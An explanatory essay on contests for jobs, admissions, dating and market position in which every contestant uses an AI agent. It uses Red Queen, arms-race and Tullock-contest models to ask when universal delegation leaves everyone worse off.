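# When every contestant uses an AI agent: Red Queen races in contests for jobs, admissions, attention, dating and market position

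## Contests decided by rank, and what it means to hand one to an AI agent

Some competitions reward everyone who reaches a standard. Everyone who drives well enough gets a licence, however many others pass. Other competitions reward people for finishing ahead of their rivals, as when one applicant gets the job, a few hundred get into the university, or one page sits at the top of the search results. In the second kind, if every contestant improves by the same amount, the same people win as before. Contestants have long bought help from résumé writers, admissions consultants and matchmakers, and they now also use AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks for a person or a firm. An agent can give one contestant an edge, but it is much less clear whether agents do any good when every contestant has one. The answer depends partly on game theory and partly on how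 particular markets work.

### Two applicants for one job

Two people, Ana and Ben, apply for the same job and would do it equally well. Each spends an evening on a cover letter. The employer reads both letters, finds them about equally good, and picks one, so each applicant has an even chance of getting the job.

Ana now pays a fee for an AI agent, which in a few minutes reads the job advertisement, rewrites her letter around it and sends it off. She is no better at the job than she was, but her letter now looks like the work of someone who wants this job in particular, and Ben's looks ordinary beside it. Her chance of getting the job rises above 50%, and Ben's falls by the same amount, although he has done nothing differently.

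Then Ben gets an agent too, and the letters are equally good and the chances even again. There is still one job, but Ana and Ben have each paid a fee, and the employer has two fluent, closely tailored letters from which it is harder to learn anything about the people who sent them.

Economists call Ana and Ben *principals* because an AI agent acts on behalf of each of them. A principal can also be a firm, as in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on how such agents may change markets. The employer is the *judge*, who ranks the contestants. Software can also be a judge. A search engine ranks pages, and many employers leave the first reading of applications to software, though it is unclear how many. Los Angeles Times' *Trapped in an AI loop* (2026) cites a survey of more than 3,000 hiring managers in which 43% of organisations used AI to screen résumés, while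 Stoller's *Robots screening robots* (2026) puts the share of companies that screen candidates with AI at nearly 90%. The survey comes from Hirevue, which sells AI hiring software, and Stoller does not give a source for her number, so they support little more than the claim that the practice is common.

The competition is a *rank-ordered contest*, because the prize goes to the contestant whom the judge places highest, however good or bad the entries are overall. The job is a *positional prize*, meaning that its supply does not grow when the contestants do better, so one contestant's gain in rank is another's loss. University places come close to this. According to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026), the California Institute of Technology last year admitted fewer than 450 students out of thousands of applicants. Better essays from all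 of them would not by themselves have made the class larger. The number of jobs is a little more flexible, since an employer who meets two outstanding people sometimes hires both, and one who trusts none of the letters may hire nobody. But more persuasive letters do not generally create vacancies.

An *external cost* is a cost that somebody's decision places on people who had no say in it. Ana's decision to use an agent has two. Ben loses part of his chance of the job, and the employer finds it harder to learn from the letters. What Ben loses, Ana gains, so his loss only moves the prospect of a job from one suitable person to another. Nobody gains what the employer loses. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same cost on a larger scale: once AI makes a tailored cover letter cheap, applications may flood employers, who then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right candidate.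 (The fees are different again. Ana and Ben bear them knowingly, and they are income for whoever sells the agents.)

### The order of the four payoffs

The usual explanation for why Ana and Ben would both pay for agents when neither ends up ahead is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by making a certain choice, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both make it than if neither does. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each can shorten his own sentence by testifying against the other, but if both testify, both serve longer than if both had kept silent.

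The order of the payoffs defines the dilemma. Ana's best outcome is that she uses an agent and Ben does not. Her second best is that neither uses one, her third is that both do, and her worst is that only Ben does. Ben's ranking is the same with the names swapped. Game theorists call these payoffs, from best to worst, temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff, and write the order as T > R > P > S.

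| | Ben writes his own letter | Ben uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes her own letter** | second best for both | worst for Ana, best for Ben |
| **Ana uses an agent** | best for Ana, worst for Ben | third best for both |

Ana does better with an agent in both columns. If Ben writes his own letter, an agent gets her the best outcome instead of the second best. If Ben uses an agent, her own agent gets her the third best instead of the worst. So she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do, and she would use an agent even if he promised to write his own letter. Ben reasons the same way, so they end up in the lower right cell, where both use agents, although both prefer the upper left, where neither does.

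Real applicants may not face this order, which combines three separate claims. T > R holds if being the only one with an agent is worth more than the fee. P > S holds if avoiding being the only one without an agent is worth more than the fee. Both seem plausible where agents are cheap and the job is worth having. The doubtful claim is R > P, that Ana and Ben are worse off when both have agents than when neither does. Each used to spend an evening on the letter, and the agent takes minutes. If saving that time outweighs the fee and any other drawbacks of the agents, there is no dilemma, because both are better off with agents even though neither has gained anything on the other.

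Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use AI agents for two purposes: to make better decisions than they could make alone, and to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with far less effort. When everyone in a rank-ordered contest sends a better entry, the improvements cancel out, but the saved effort is still a gain unless contestants put it back into competing. So far there is more assertion than evidence about whether they do. CareerBoom (2026), a company that sells a job-application agent, says it built the product "to give that time back". Mahathi Vinapamula, a business graduate who had used AI at every stage of a yearlong search, told the Los Angeles Times that AI had automated much of the process but "also creates a lot more work". An advertisement and one graduate's experience in a weak labour market cannot settle the matter, but they point to an effect that the example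 with a single job hides. Ana and Ben have no other vacancy on which to spend the free evening. Where there are many vacancies, each of them can use the time saved on one letter to apply for another job.

"Neither has an agent" also suggests that Ana and Ben began level, and in some contests they did not. Private admissions counsellors often charge thousands of dollars, and Michael Koppenheffer, an executive at the education company EAB, told CNN that for many students AI is "the college counselor they can't afford". Suppose Ben had such a counsellor and Ana had nobody. Giving both of them agents may then bring Ana closer to Ben and leave her better off than before. She may also gain if she would be the better employee but writes badly, because an agent could help the employer see what her own letter hid. If even one contestant gains, the claim that "everyone ends up worse off" is false.

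### Three degrees of delegation

Ana's agent wrote and sent her letter. It could have done less or much more, and the likely effects on everyone else depend on how much it does.

The mildest form is *polishing*. The principal decides which job to apply for, writes the entry and submits it, and the AI corrects the prose or suggests a better opening. Shahidi and colleagues call this kind of help advisory, and contrast it with a direct approach in which the agent performs the whole task. Direct help begins with *submitting*, where the principal picks the contest and the AI produces and sends the entry. In *choosing*, the agent also decides which contests to enter. It finds the vacancies, judges which suit its principal, and applies.

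Vendors already sell these as settings of one product. AI Job Search Tools (2026), whose platform scans more than a million American job postings a month, offers a manual mode in which the user oversees everything, a hybrid mode with a 24-hour review window, and an "Auto-Pilot" that applies to matching positions as soon as employers post them. In the hybrid mode, an application presumably goes out unless the user steps in, so a user who doesn't respond may have approved it or may have been too busy to look. CareerBoom's agent searches more than five million new listings a month, matches them against the user's profile, tailors the documents and submits them. Users can review each opportunity first or let the whole process run.

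Formal approval is not a very good test of who is doing the work. Social Media Today's *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users* describes LinkedIn's Premium Apply Assistant, which picks out the roles that best fit a paying member, fills in the forms, drafts an introductory letter and marks how ready each part is. The member must still approve each application before it is submitted. Social Media Today suspects that many members will apply for whatever the system proposes without checking the details. That is a guess, though a reasonable one, and if it is right, the assistant is in practice choosing the jobs as well as writing the applications.

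The distinction matters because each further step removes a limit on the number of entries. A person who uses software only to polish her letters is still limited by the time she has to send them. Once software writes and sends them, the limit becomes a price or a quota. CareerBoom, for example, sets a monthly number of applications for each subscription plan. Once the software also chooses the jobs, it can apply for ones she hasn't decided she wants. Crowding then becomes a serious possibility. Applications could also become less meaningful, since applying used to be some evidence that the applicant had thought about the job.

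Choosing can also occur without the other two. China's national university entrance examination, the *gaokao*, ranks candidates before AI tools help them decide where to apply. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) describes a free Ministry of Education system that recommends options based on a candidate's exam ranking and elective subjects, and a planning agent from Alibaba that competes with similar services from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These tools can only help a candidate use her score well, not improve it, and if many candidates with similar rankings receive similar advice, they may compete again for places at the same universities.

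### What agents now do for contestants

The Los Angeles Times reports that graduates use AI to search for job openings, tailor their résumés to each one, send applications in bulk and rehearse for interviews. Applicants to American universities use chatbots to draft essays and draw up lists of colleges, often in place of a paid counsellor. According to CNN, some universities are testing their own AI tools for evaluating the essays.

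In dating, the most common use is still polishing. People have chatbots draft their messages and interpret the ones they receive, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Some services take over more. Los Angeles Times' *Swipeless online dating?* (2026) describes a voice program on the app Known that interviews a user for about 15 minutes and proposes a match weeks later. Hindustan Times' *Cheat code* describes a client of the Indian app Flutrr whose AI avatar chats with the avatars of possible partners, and KSL's *AI enters the chaotic world of online dating. User beware* mentions a pilot of the same idea at Grindr. Because each dater is both a contestant and someone else's judge, such an avatar also does some of the judging.

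People competing for attention online use AI to write their posts and comments. LinkedIn now has so many of these that it is trying to reduce what Social Media Today calls "AI slop" in its feed. Sellers have been competing through algorithms the longest. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms. Some of these programs, such as those that entered the German petrol market in 2017, predate chatbots and only set prices.

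### The question

Jeremy Schifeling, a career coach whom Stoller interviewed about hiring, calls the result an "AI arms race that no one wins". Somebody still gets the job, and may be very pleased with the agent that helped, so this is literally false. It makes better sense as a claim about the contestants' prospects before the judge decides. Each might have the same chance as before, despite having paid for an agent and gone to the trouble of using it, or might be competing for a prize that is now worth less.

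Shahidi and colleagues accept that this can happen. They write that adopting an agent may be rational for each person and each firm while the combined result is worse than it could have been, particularly where one agent's actions harm others. They leave the net effect on welfare to empirical research. Hadfield and Koh also leave open whether agents that search on people's behalf will crowd one another, and whether the crowding could erase the gains from easier search. The order of the four payoffs shows what must be true for the pessimists to be right, and they cannot take R > P for granted. When does delegation by everyone leave every principal worse off than delegation by no one?

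## The Red Queen effect, told apart from arms races, rat races and races to the bottom

Ana and Ben each paid for an agent and ended up with the same chances they had before. Biologists and economists call this a *Red Queen effect*, in which everyone improves or spends more but relative positions stay the same. The term differs in meaning from "arms race" and "rat race", although people often use all three interchangeably for any unpleasant competition. A Red Queen effect alone does not imply that Ana and Ben lost anything.

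### From Carroll to Van Valen

The Red Queen effect takes its name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can, and when they stop they are still under the tree where they began. Alice says that in her country, running like that would generally get you somewhere else. The Queen replies that here "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The landscape seems to move along with them, and nobody is racing against them.

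In 1973 Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, published "A New Evolutionary Law" in *Evolutionary Theory*, his own in-house journal, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He claimed, based on fossils, that within a group of related organisms, a lineage's chance of dying out stays about the same however long it has lasted. This is surprising, because if natural selection keeps improving a lineage, an old one should be safer than a young one. Van Valen's explanation was that a species has to cope with other species, which are evolving too. When a predator gets faster, life gets harder for its prey even if the climate hasn't changed. He treated the struggle as a zero-sum game, which *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* defines as one where each participant's gain exactly balances the losses of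 the others.

The Red Queen was therefore a hypothesis about why extinction is constant, and the fossils could support the law without supporting the hypothesis. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) argue against the hypothesis in *Reining in the Red Queen*. In their simple evolutionary game with three species, all three kept adapting in very few of the possible outcomes. They also argue that species that help one another can make an ecosystem more productive, which leaves more to compete for. Their game is no closer to a real ecosystem than Van Valen's picture was, but their point about productivity also applies to markets, where one competitor can gain without another losing if the total available can grow through what they do.

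### Three tests

Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, gives the example of a forest. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more sunlight, so over the generations all the trees become taller. They still collect the same amount of sunlight on average, and they spend much more of their resources on holding themselves up. The example combines three claims that need separate tests:

- **Position:** once everyone has responded, do relative positions return to where they were?
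- **Escalation:** does the level of effort keep rising?
- **Payoff:** is each contestant worse off, in absolute terms, than if nobody had made the effort?

For the trees, the answers on position and payoff are yes. The answer on escalation is yes only for a while, because at some height another metre of trunk must harm a tree more than the extra light helps it.

Only the position test defines the Red Queen effect. Passing it doesn't show whether spending escalates or whether the contestants end up worse off. Suppose that Ana and Ben each pay $20 for an agent that frees an evening for them. If they value the evening at $60, each is $40 better off. If they value it at only $10, each is $10 worse off. In both cases they pay once and stop, so there is no escalation. Their ranking also stays the same as before in both cases, so it can't show whether the agents helped or hurt them.

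### The Red Queen in economics

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004) took the title of *Running to Keep in the Same Place* from the Queen's remark. They study people who care about their status, meaning their rank in the consumption of one visible good, such as cars. Each person's rank depends on what the others buy, so buying a car becomes a strategic decision. In equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only her own spending, people with higher incomes buy better cars. The ranking by car is therefore the same as the ranking by income, and it would have been the same if everyone had spent less. Yet each person spends an inefficiently large amount. In an earlier version of the paper, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) state that each person spends more on visible goods, and has lower utility, than if nobody cared about status.

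The answers here are yes on position, yes on payoff and no on escalation, because spending is too high but stays the same until incomes change. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and utility is lower at each level of income. This compares a person on $50,000 in a poorer society with a person on $50,000 in a richer one, who has more people above her. Someone whose own income has grown may still be better off.

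Hopkins and Kornienko also find that the poor are worse off in a more equal society. This is probably because when incomes are close together, a slightly better car moves its buyer ahead of more people, so buying one is more tempting. But the result depends on people comparing ranks. Hopkins finds in *Cardinal Sins?* that if people compare amounts instead, greater inequality can lower welfare at every income level.

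William Baumol, an economist who studied entrepreneurs, took up the phrase in *Red-Queen games* (2004), whose subtitle lists arms races, the rule of law and market economies. Schramm, Litan and Baumol (2010) connect arms races to the rule of law in *Good Capitalism, Bad Capitalism, and the Economics of Growth and Prosperity*. In their account, medieval kings replaced wooden castles with stone ones, then had to pay for artillery and mercenaries, and the sum they needed kept rising. To raise money they had to grant rights, first to the magnates and later to towns and commoners, which helped to establish the rule of law. The account is rather simple for several centuries of history, but it describes a race that impoverished the contestants and benefited people outside it. Baumol makes a similar case for competition between firms.

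### Neighbouring terms

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave *arms race* a precise meaning in "Arms races between and within species" (1979). An adaptation in one lineage makes a counter-adaptation worthwhile in another, which makes a further adaptation worthwhile in the first, and so on. Escalation defines an arms race, and the two sides need not return to their original relative positions, because one can win. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits, and they may pull ahead. Dawkins and Krebs also separate symmetric races, in which both sides improve the same thing, from asymmetric ones, such as attack against defence. If Ana and Ben kept buying better agents, their race would be symmetric. A race between applicants who use AI to write and employers who use software to detect it would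 be asymmetric, and there is no particular reason to expect it to end level.

The *rat race* in George Akerlof's "The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales" (1976) takes place on assembly lines. An employer cannot see how able each worker is and pays everyone on a line according to the line's average output. More able workers choose a faster line than they would like, to keep less able workers from joining them and pulling down the average. Everyone except the least able therefore works faster than they would if employers could see ability directly. The speed is excessive, but it doesn't keep rising. It also isn't pure waste, because a fast line is harder on weaker workers, so the speed a worker accepts is a *signal* of ability.

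Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) is about positional prizes, which Hirsch called positional goods. He compared competing for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. The term *positional competition* refers to the conditions under which a Red Queen effect is likely, and does not specify how much people will spend or whether they will keep spending more.

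In the *tragedy of the commons*, which Garrett Hardin described in 1968, each herder adds cattle to a shared pasture until the grass runs out. The harm doesn't depend on rank, because a herder loses when the pasture fails even if he doesn't care whether his neighbour has more cows. An employer's time for reading applications may also be a commons. If so, applicants can harm one another even without changing anyone's rank.

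In a *race to the bottom*, contestants compete by lowering some standard, as when governments cut taxes or relax safety rules to attract companies. Much of the harm may fall on people who are not contestants, such as the workers the rules protected. Applicants are in a race to the bottom in honesty when they exaggerate because they think their rivals do.

| | Do positions return? | Does effort keep rising? | Is each contestant worse off? |
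|---|---|---|---|
| **Red Queen effect** | Yes, by definition | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| **Arms race** | Not necessarily, as one side may win | Yes, while the race lasts | Often, but a winner may gain |
| **Rat race (Akerlof)** | Yes, workers end up in order of ability | No, it is too high but steady | All except the least able, compared with a world where employers can see ability |
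| **Positional competition (Hirsch)** | Often, because the supply is fixed | Possibly, as incomes grow | Depends on what they spend |
| **Tragedy of the commons** | Rank plays no part | Until the resource runs down | Yes |
| **Race to the bottom** | Often | Standards fall until something stops them | Often, and outsiders may be too |

### Hard cases

A theatre audience standing up is a common illustration of wasted effort. Someone in the front row stands, the people behind stand to see past him, and soon everyone has the same view as before and tired legs. Their relative positions are unchanged and they are all worse off, but the effort doesn't escalate unless people start climbing on the seats. This assumes that everyone is equally tall. Otherwise, a child who could see well enough while everyone was sitting may now see nothing, and a tall man may see better than he did at the start, because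 standing makes height matter more. AI agents could likewise change what the judge's ranking rewards. An applicant whose main advantage was writing well would lose it if everyone's letters became fluent, which is a real loss of position rather than a Red Queen effect.

Exam coaching is harder to classify, because its effects depend on who gets it and what it teaches. If a hundred pupils compete for ten places and the same coach raises every score by ten marks, the same ten pupils get in. If only some families can pay, their children move up the ranking, the others move down, and the original order doesn't return. Escalation is quite possible, since parents who hear that others are buying two hours a week can buy three, until they run out of money or their children run out of time. Coaching that teaches pupils to guess what examiners want has little value after the exam, but a pupil who learned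 algebra from it may be better off even if she did not get a place.

Baumol (2002) argues in *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Growth* that competing firms match one another's spending on innovation much as hostile countries match military budgets, because each is afraid to fall behind. Parker (2016), whose lecture notes *Technological Change and Dynamic Equilibrium* explain Baumol's later version of the idea, considers a firm that stops doing research. At first it is better off, since it can pay the savings to its shareholders. Then its rivals' inventions push prices down while its own costs stay high, and eventually it has to leave the industry. Firms that stay in the race spend what they earn from old inventions on looking for new ones, and end up with only an ordinary return on their capital.

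If new competitors can enter easily, the firms are not clearly worse off for racing, because entry would drive profits down to an ordinary return even without any research. They are worse off if they could have kept newcomers out and agreed to stop, but their customers would then have missed out on the cheaper and better products that the race produces. Baumol, in *Entrepreneurship and Innovation*, puts the growth in American income per head over two centuries at 2,000 percent or more, and says that entrepreneurs "arguably" played a critical part in it. Nobody can say how much of this growth came from rivalry, but even a small share would be a very large benefit to weigh against the cost of the research.

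Races between inventors can still be wasteful. If two firms would have reached the same patent a week apart, the public gets little for the second firm's research. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, notes that in theoretical models there may be too much innovation when the innovator profits mainly by taking business from rivals rather than by expanding the market, but he thinks it safe to assume that broad pro-innovation policies benefit society. Baumol accepts that ingenuity can be useless. A firm might devise a new legal argument that persuades a regulator to give it a larger share of an industry's profits, and the firm that loses out must then spend money defending itself. These firms face the same pressure to keep up as inventors do, but they make nothing new in responding to it. The effect on everyone else depends on what contestants have to do to win. Applicants who compete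 by learning to do the job are more like the inventors, while those who compete by describing themselves better are more like the firm with the legal argument.

### An experiment with rival programs

Competition can also improve the competitors by a standard outside the contest. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors fight in a simulated computer's memory. A warrior can overwrite any instruction in that memory, including its opponents', and wins by making the others crash. The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors and repeatedly alter them, keeping the versions that fought best.

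As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs that people had written. Together, these warriors beat or drew with 96.3% of the human programs, but a single warrior did so against only 27.9% on average, so each was good mainly against the opponent it had trained on. In the main experiment, the researchers ran 96 lineages from different human programs. In each round, the model evolved a new warrior to defeat either the most recent champions or all earlier ones. The researchers then matched the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. On average, the share that a champion beat or drew with rose from round to round. One warrior defeated about 80% of the human programs, but the researchers picked it as an example of a strong one, so that figure is not the average.

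Absolute skill rose, but the experiment does not show that rivals kept pace, because old champions never changed. A warrior that lost to its successor could not adapt and win its position back, as a competing firm or applicant could. As an extension, Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time. They also found that winning a round did not always mean general progress, because sometimes one champion beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Training against the longer history of opponents instead of only the latest one cut the number of these cycles by 77%. Results among the warriors alone could therefore not have shown how far they had improved, which made the fixed set of human-written programs essential. The payoff test does not apply to the warriors, because they give up no money or free time to compete.

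## When delegation by everyone is a prisoner's dilemma

The claim that Ana and Ben both lose by using agents rests on four premises:

1. The prize is fixed. The agents don't create a second job or make the first one more valuable.
2. An agent raises its user's chance of winning if the rival has none.
3. The rival can get an equally good agent.
4. Using an agent costs the contestants something that they don't get back when both use one.

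When the advantages cancel, Ana and Ben are worse off only if they also lose something by using agents. It isn't obvious what that would be, since an agent is cheap and saves hours of work. A simple mathematical model of a contest makes the loss easier to look for.

### The contest as a raffle

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modelled a contest as a raffle. Each unit of effort is a ticket, and a contestant's chance of winning is her share of the tickets. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026), Tullock had court trials and other two-party conflicts in mind, and economists have since applied his model to lobbying, elections and research races. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to study Bitcoin mining, which is close to a real raffle.

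Let V be the value of the job, x₁ Ana's effort and x₂ Ben's, and c₁ and c₂ what a unit of effort costs each of them. Ana's expected payoff is her chance of winning times V, minus the cost of her effort:

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

An extra unit of effort raises her expected winnings by V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². This gets smaller the more she has already done, so she stops when it has fallen to c₁. Ben stops when V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² has fallen to c₂. Dividing one condition by the other gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so both spend the same amount, and the one whose effort is cheaper gets more of it for the money. Ana's chance of winning is then c₂/(c₁ + c₂), each of them spends V·c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)², and Ana's payoff is

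V·c₂²/(c₁ + c₂)²

Suppose neither contestant has an agent yet, the job is worth 100 to each, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. Each puts in 25 units of effort and has an even chance of getting the job. That chance is worth 50, so each comes out 25 ahead on average. Together they spend 50. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) defines *dissipation* as the ratio of what the contestants spend to what the prize is worth, which here is 50%.

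Now Ana gets an agent that halves the cost of her effort. She raises her effort to 44.4 units, which cost her 22.2. Ben cuts his from 25 to 22.2, because extra effort gets him less against a stronger rival. Her chance of getting the job is now two in three, and she keeps 44.4 while he keeps 11.1. When Ben gets the same agent, each puts in 50 units of effort at a cost of 25, their chances are even again, and each keeps 25, as before.

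In Tullock's model, contestants put all the effort they save back into competing. Only the ratio of their efforts affects their chances, so making effort easier for both is like halving the price of raffle tickets, after which everyone buys twice as many. If something stopped them at 25 units, they would keep the savings. The model also assumes that somebody considers whether each unit is worth the effort, and an agent told only to beat Ben might not stop at 50.

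Free agents therefore leave Ana and Ben exactly where they started. This is a Red Queen effect, and it harms neither of them.

### Adding a fee

If each agent costs 5, the payoffs are as follows, with Ana's first:

| | Ben has no agent | Ben has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana has no agent** | 25, 25 | 11.1, 39.4 |
| **Ana has an agent** | 39.4, 11.1 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ana does better with an agent whatever Ben does: she keeps 39.4 instead of 25 if he has no agent, and 20 instead of 11.1 if he has one. The same is true of Ben, so both buy agents and keep 20 each, when they would have kept 25 each if neither had bought one.

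The dilemma depends on the size of the fee. If Ben has no agent, one is worth 19.4 to Ana, because it raises what she keeps from 25 to 44.4. If he has one, hers is worth only 13.9, raising what she keeps from 11.1 to 25. If the fee is below 13.9, buying is always the better choice. Between 13.9 and 19.4, an agent is worth buying only if the rival doesn't have one, so only one of them buys. Above 19.4, nobody buys.

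A seller with no competitors would charge each of them just under 13.9. Both would pay and keep only slightly more than 11.1, which is what Ben kept when he was the only one without an agent. Better agents would leave them with even less. An agent that cut the cost of effort by nine-tenths would be worth about 24.2 to someone whose rival had one, so the fee could take nearly everything she would otherwise keep. Competition between sellers would push the fee down towards the cost of running the agent.

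A low fee can also add up. Suppose a new version halves the cost of effort again, for another 5. Because only the ratio of costs matters, Ana and Ben face the same choice as before, and both buy it. After five versions, they have each paid the whole 25.

Some evidence of a similar dilemma comes from human agents. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) estimated what the parties to a dispute gain by hiring lawyers. Part of their evidence came from New Jersey wage disputes that went to final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. Each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, and the two sides together were worse off when they did. Lawyers may have helped at first by moderating their clients' biases. But over the years nearly everyone came to use them, although agreeing not to would have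 been cheaper and apparently would not have changed the outcomes. If two parties who know each other cannot agree to forgo lawyers, hundreds of applicants who have never met are unlikely to agree to forgo AI agents. But lawyers are expensive, and the fee for an AI agent could be small enough that other drawbacks matter more.

### Other sources of loss

Even if the agents are free, Ana and Ben may both be worse off if using them changes something else about the contest. The table shows the effect of one change at a time.

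| What changes when both have agents | What each of them keeps |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 25 |
| Each pays a fee of 5 | 20 |
| The employer's extra costs reduce the value of the job to 90 | 22.5 |
| A third contestant enters | 11.1 |
| A small lead counts for more (decisiveness rises from 1 to 1.5) | 12.5 |

If the employer spends more on reading applications and accepts lower profits, Ana and Ben lose nothing, but they do lose if the employer recovers the money through a lower salary or makes them sit another test.

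Lost information works in a similar way. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which AI helps with routine work. Once the AI is good enough, everyone relies on it and the entries no longer reveal who is able. The able contestants lose and the others gain, at least at first. Everyone loses only if the employer responds in a way that hurts them all, for example by offering less to a new employee whose ability it can't judge.

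AI can leave applicants worse off even when the employer learns as much as before. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows how this can happen when applicants try to prove their ability. In a simple case with invented numbers, each unit of quality in a letter costs a strong applicant 1 and a weak one 2, and being recognised as strong is worth 100. The weak applicant would imitate any letter of less than 50 units, so the strong one has to write one of 50, which costs her 50. AI then reduces the costs per unit to 0.4 and 0.5. The weak applicant would now imitate any letter of less than 200 units, so the strong one has to produce 200, at a cost of 80. The employer can still tell them apart, but the strong applicant's net gain falls from 50 to 20. She loses because AI cut the weak applicant's costs by a larger proportion than hers. If it had halved both, she would have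 needed a letter of 100 units, which would have cost her 50, as before.

**More entrants.** When n equal contestants compete for a prize worth V in Tullock's model, each keeps V/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Two contestants use up 50% of the prize, ten use up 90%, and a hundred use up 99%. This assumes that each unit of effort costs as much as the last. If effort gets more expensive the more one does, contestants keep some of the prize even in a large field. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula for this case, in which dissipation never exceeds half the prize if the cost rises with the square of effort. But in the signalling contests that the paper studies, a growing field of similar rivals eventually uses up the whole prize.

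When a third contestant joins Ana and Ben, each of them keeps 13.9 less than before. The newcomer keeps 11.1 and would otherwise have had nothing, so not all of their loss is waste. What kept the newcomer out before also matters. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón considers people who can either enter a contest or do something productive instead. They keep entering until they would gain no more from the contest than from the alternative. If entering means giving up something worth 25, there is room for two contestants. If an agent reduces what they give up to 4, there is room for five, and at 1 there is room for ten.

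Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue that the cost of entering should count towards dissipation. For example, two contestants might together spend 50 on effort and 50 on entering, five might spend 80 and 20, and ten might spend 90 and 10, for a total of 100 each time. If anyone willing to bear the entry cost could already enter, the contestants had no surplus for the agents to destroy. Extra entrants do more harm to existing contestants if something other than cost had kept rivals out, such as not having heard of the job.

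Going without an agent is also harder when there are more contestants. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a contestant with two rivals will stay out if her cost of effort, relative to the value of the prize, is higher than theirs combined. If both rivals have agents that halve their costs and she has none, she is exactly at this limit, and her best choice is to make no effort. With an agent of her own, she would get 11.1.

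**More decisive contests.** *Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In Tullock's model it is the exponent r in Ana's chance of winning, x₁ʳ/(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ). At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and at r = 1 it is the raffle. When Ana and Ben make equal efforts, 1% more effort raises her chance by r/4 of a percentage point, which is worth rV/400. She stops adding effort when this gain equals 1% of what she spends, so each of them spends rV/4.

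With a prize of 100, each of the two contestants spends 12.5 at r = 0.5, 25 at r = 1 and 37.5 at r = 1.5. At r = 1.5, each is left with 12.5. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) has the same result, with each of two contestants keeping an eighth of the prize. At r = 2, their combined spending equals the whole prize.

AI could raise or lower decisiveness. A program that scores every application and passes on only the highest may turn a small lead into a near-certain win. But if all the letters read alike, the employer may choose almost at random. If r falls from 1 to 0.5, Ana and Ben each keep 37.5 and are better off than before they had agents, although the employer is probably worse off.

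### Contests that are not raffles

One reason to use the raffle is that it belongs to the only family of models that meets three conditions, according to results by other economists that He and colleagues describe. First, more effort must raise a contestant's own chance of winning and lower everyone else's. Second, the relative chances of two contestants must not depend on a third. Third, if everyone multiplies their effort by the same number, the chances must stay the same.

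Each of these can fail in practice. Corchón describes a league of three teams, two of which have an even chance of coming first. If the third team doesn't play, one of those two is certain to beat the other. The condition about multiplying effort is more important here, because it made equal agents harmless.

In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed a model of *tournaments* to explain pay within firms. The judge sees each contestant's effort plus some luck, and the higher total wins. The chances therefore depend on the difference between the efforts rather than their ratio. Suppose that luck can shift the gap between Ana and Ben by up to 10 units either way, with every amount equally likely. Each extra unit of effort then raises Ana's chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 when the prize is 100. If x units of effort cost x²/2, another unit costs about x, so both stop at 5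 units, spend 12.5 and keep 37.5 on average. If agents halve the cost of any amount of effort, both stop at 10 units, spend 25 and keep 25 on average.

Here the agents cost nothing and their advantages cancelled out, but both contestants still ended up worse off. Their efforts doubled while luck stayed the same, so 1% more effort now raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point instead of a quarter, which in effect makes the contest twice as decisive. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a related model with many contestants, in which the cost of effort also rises with its square. According to its formula, contestants spend a larger share of the prizes' value on effort when the cost of effort falls or the prizes get bigger, and the share can exceed 100%.

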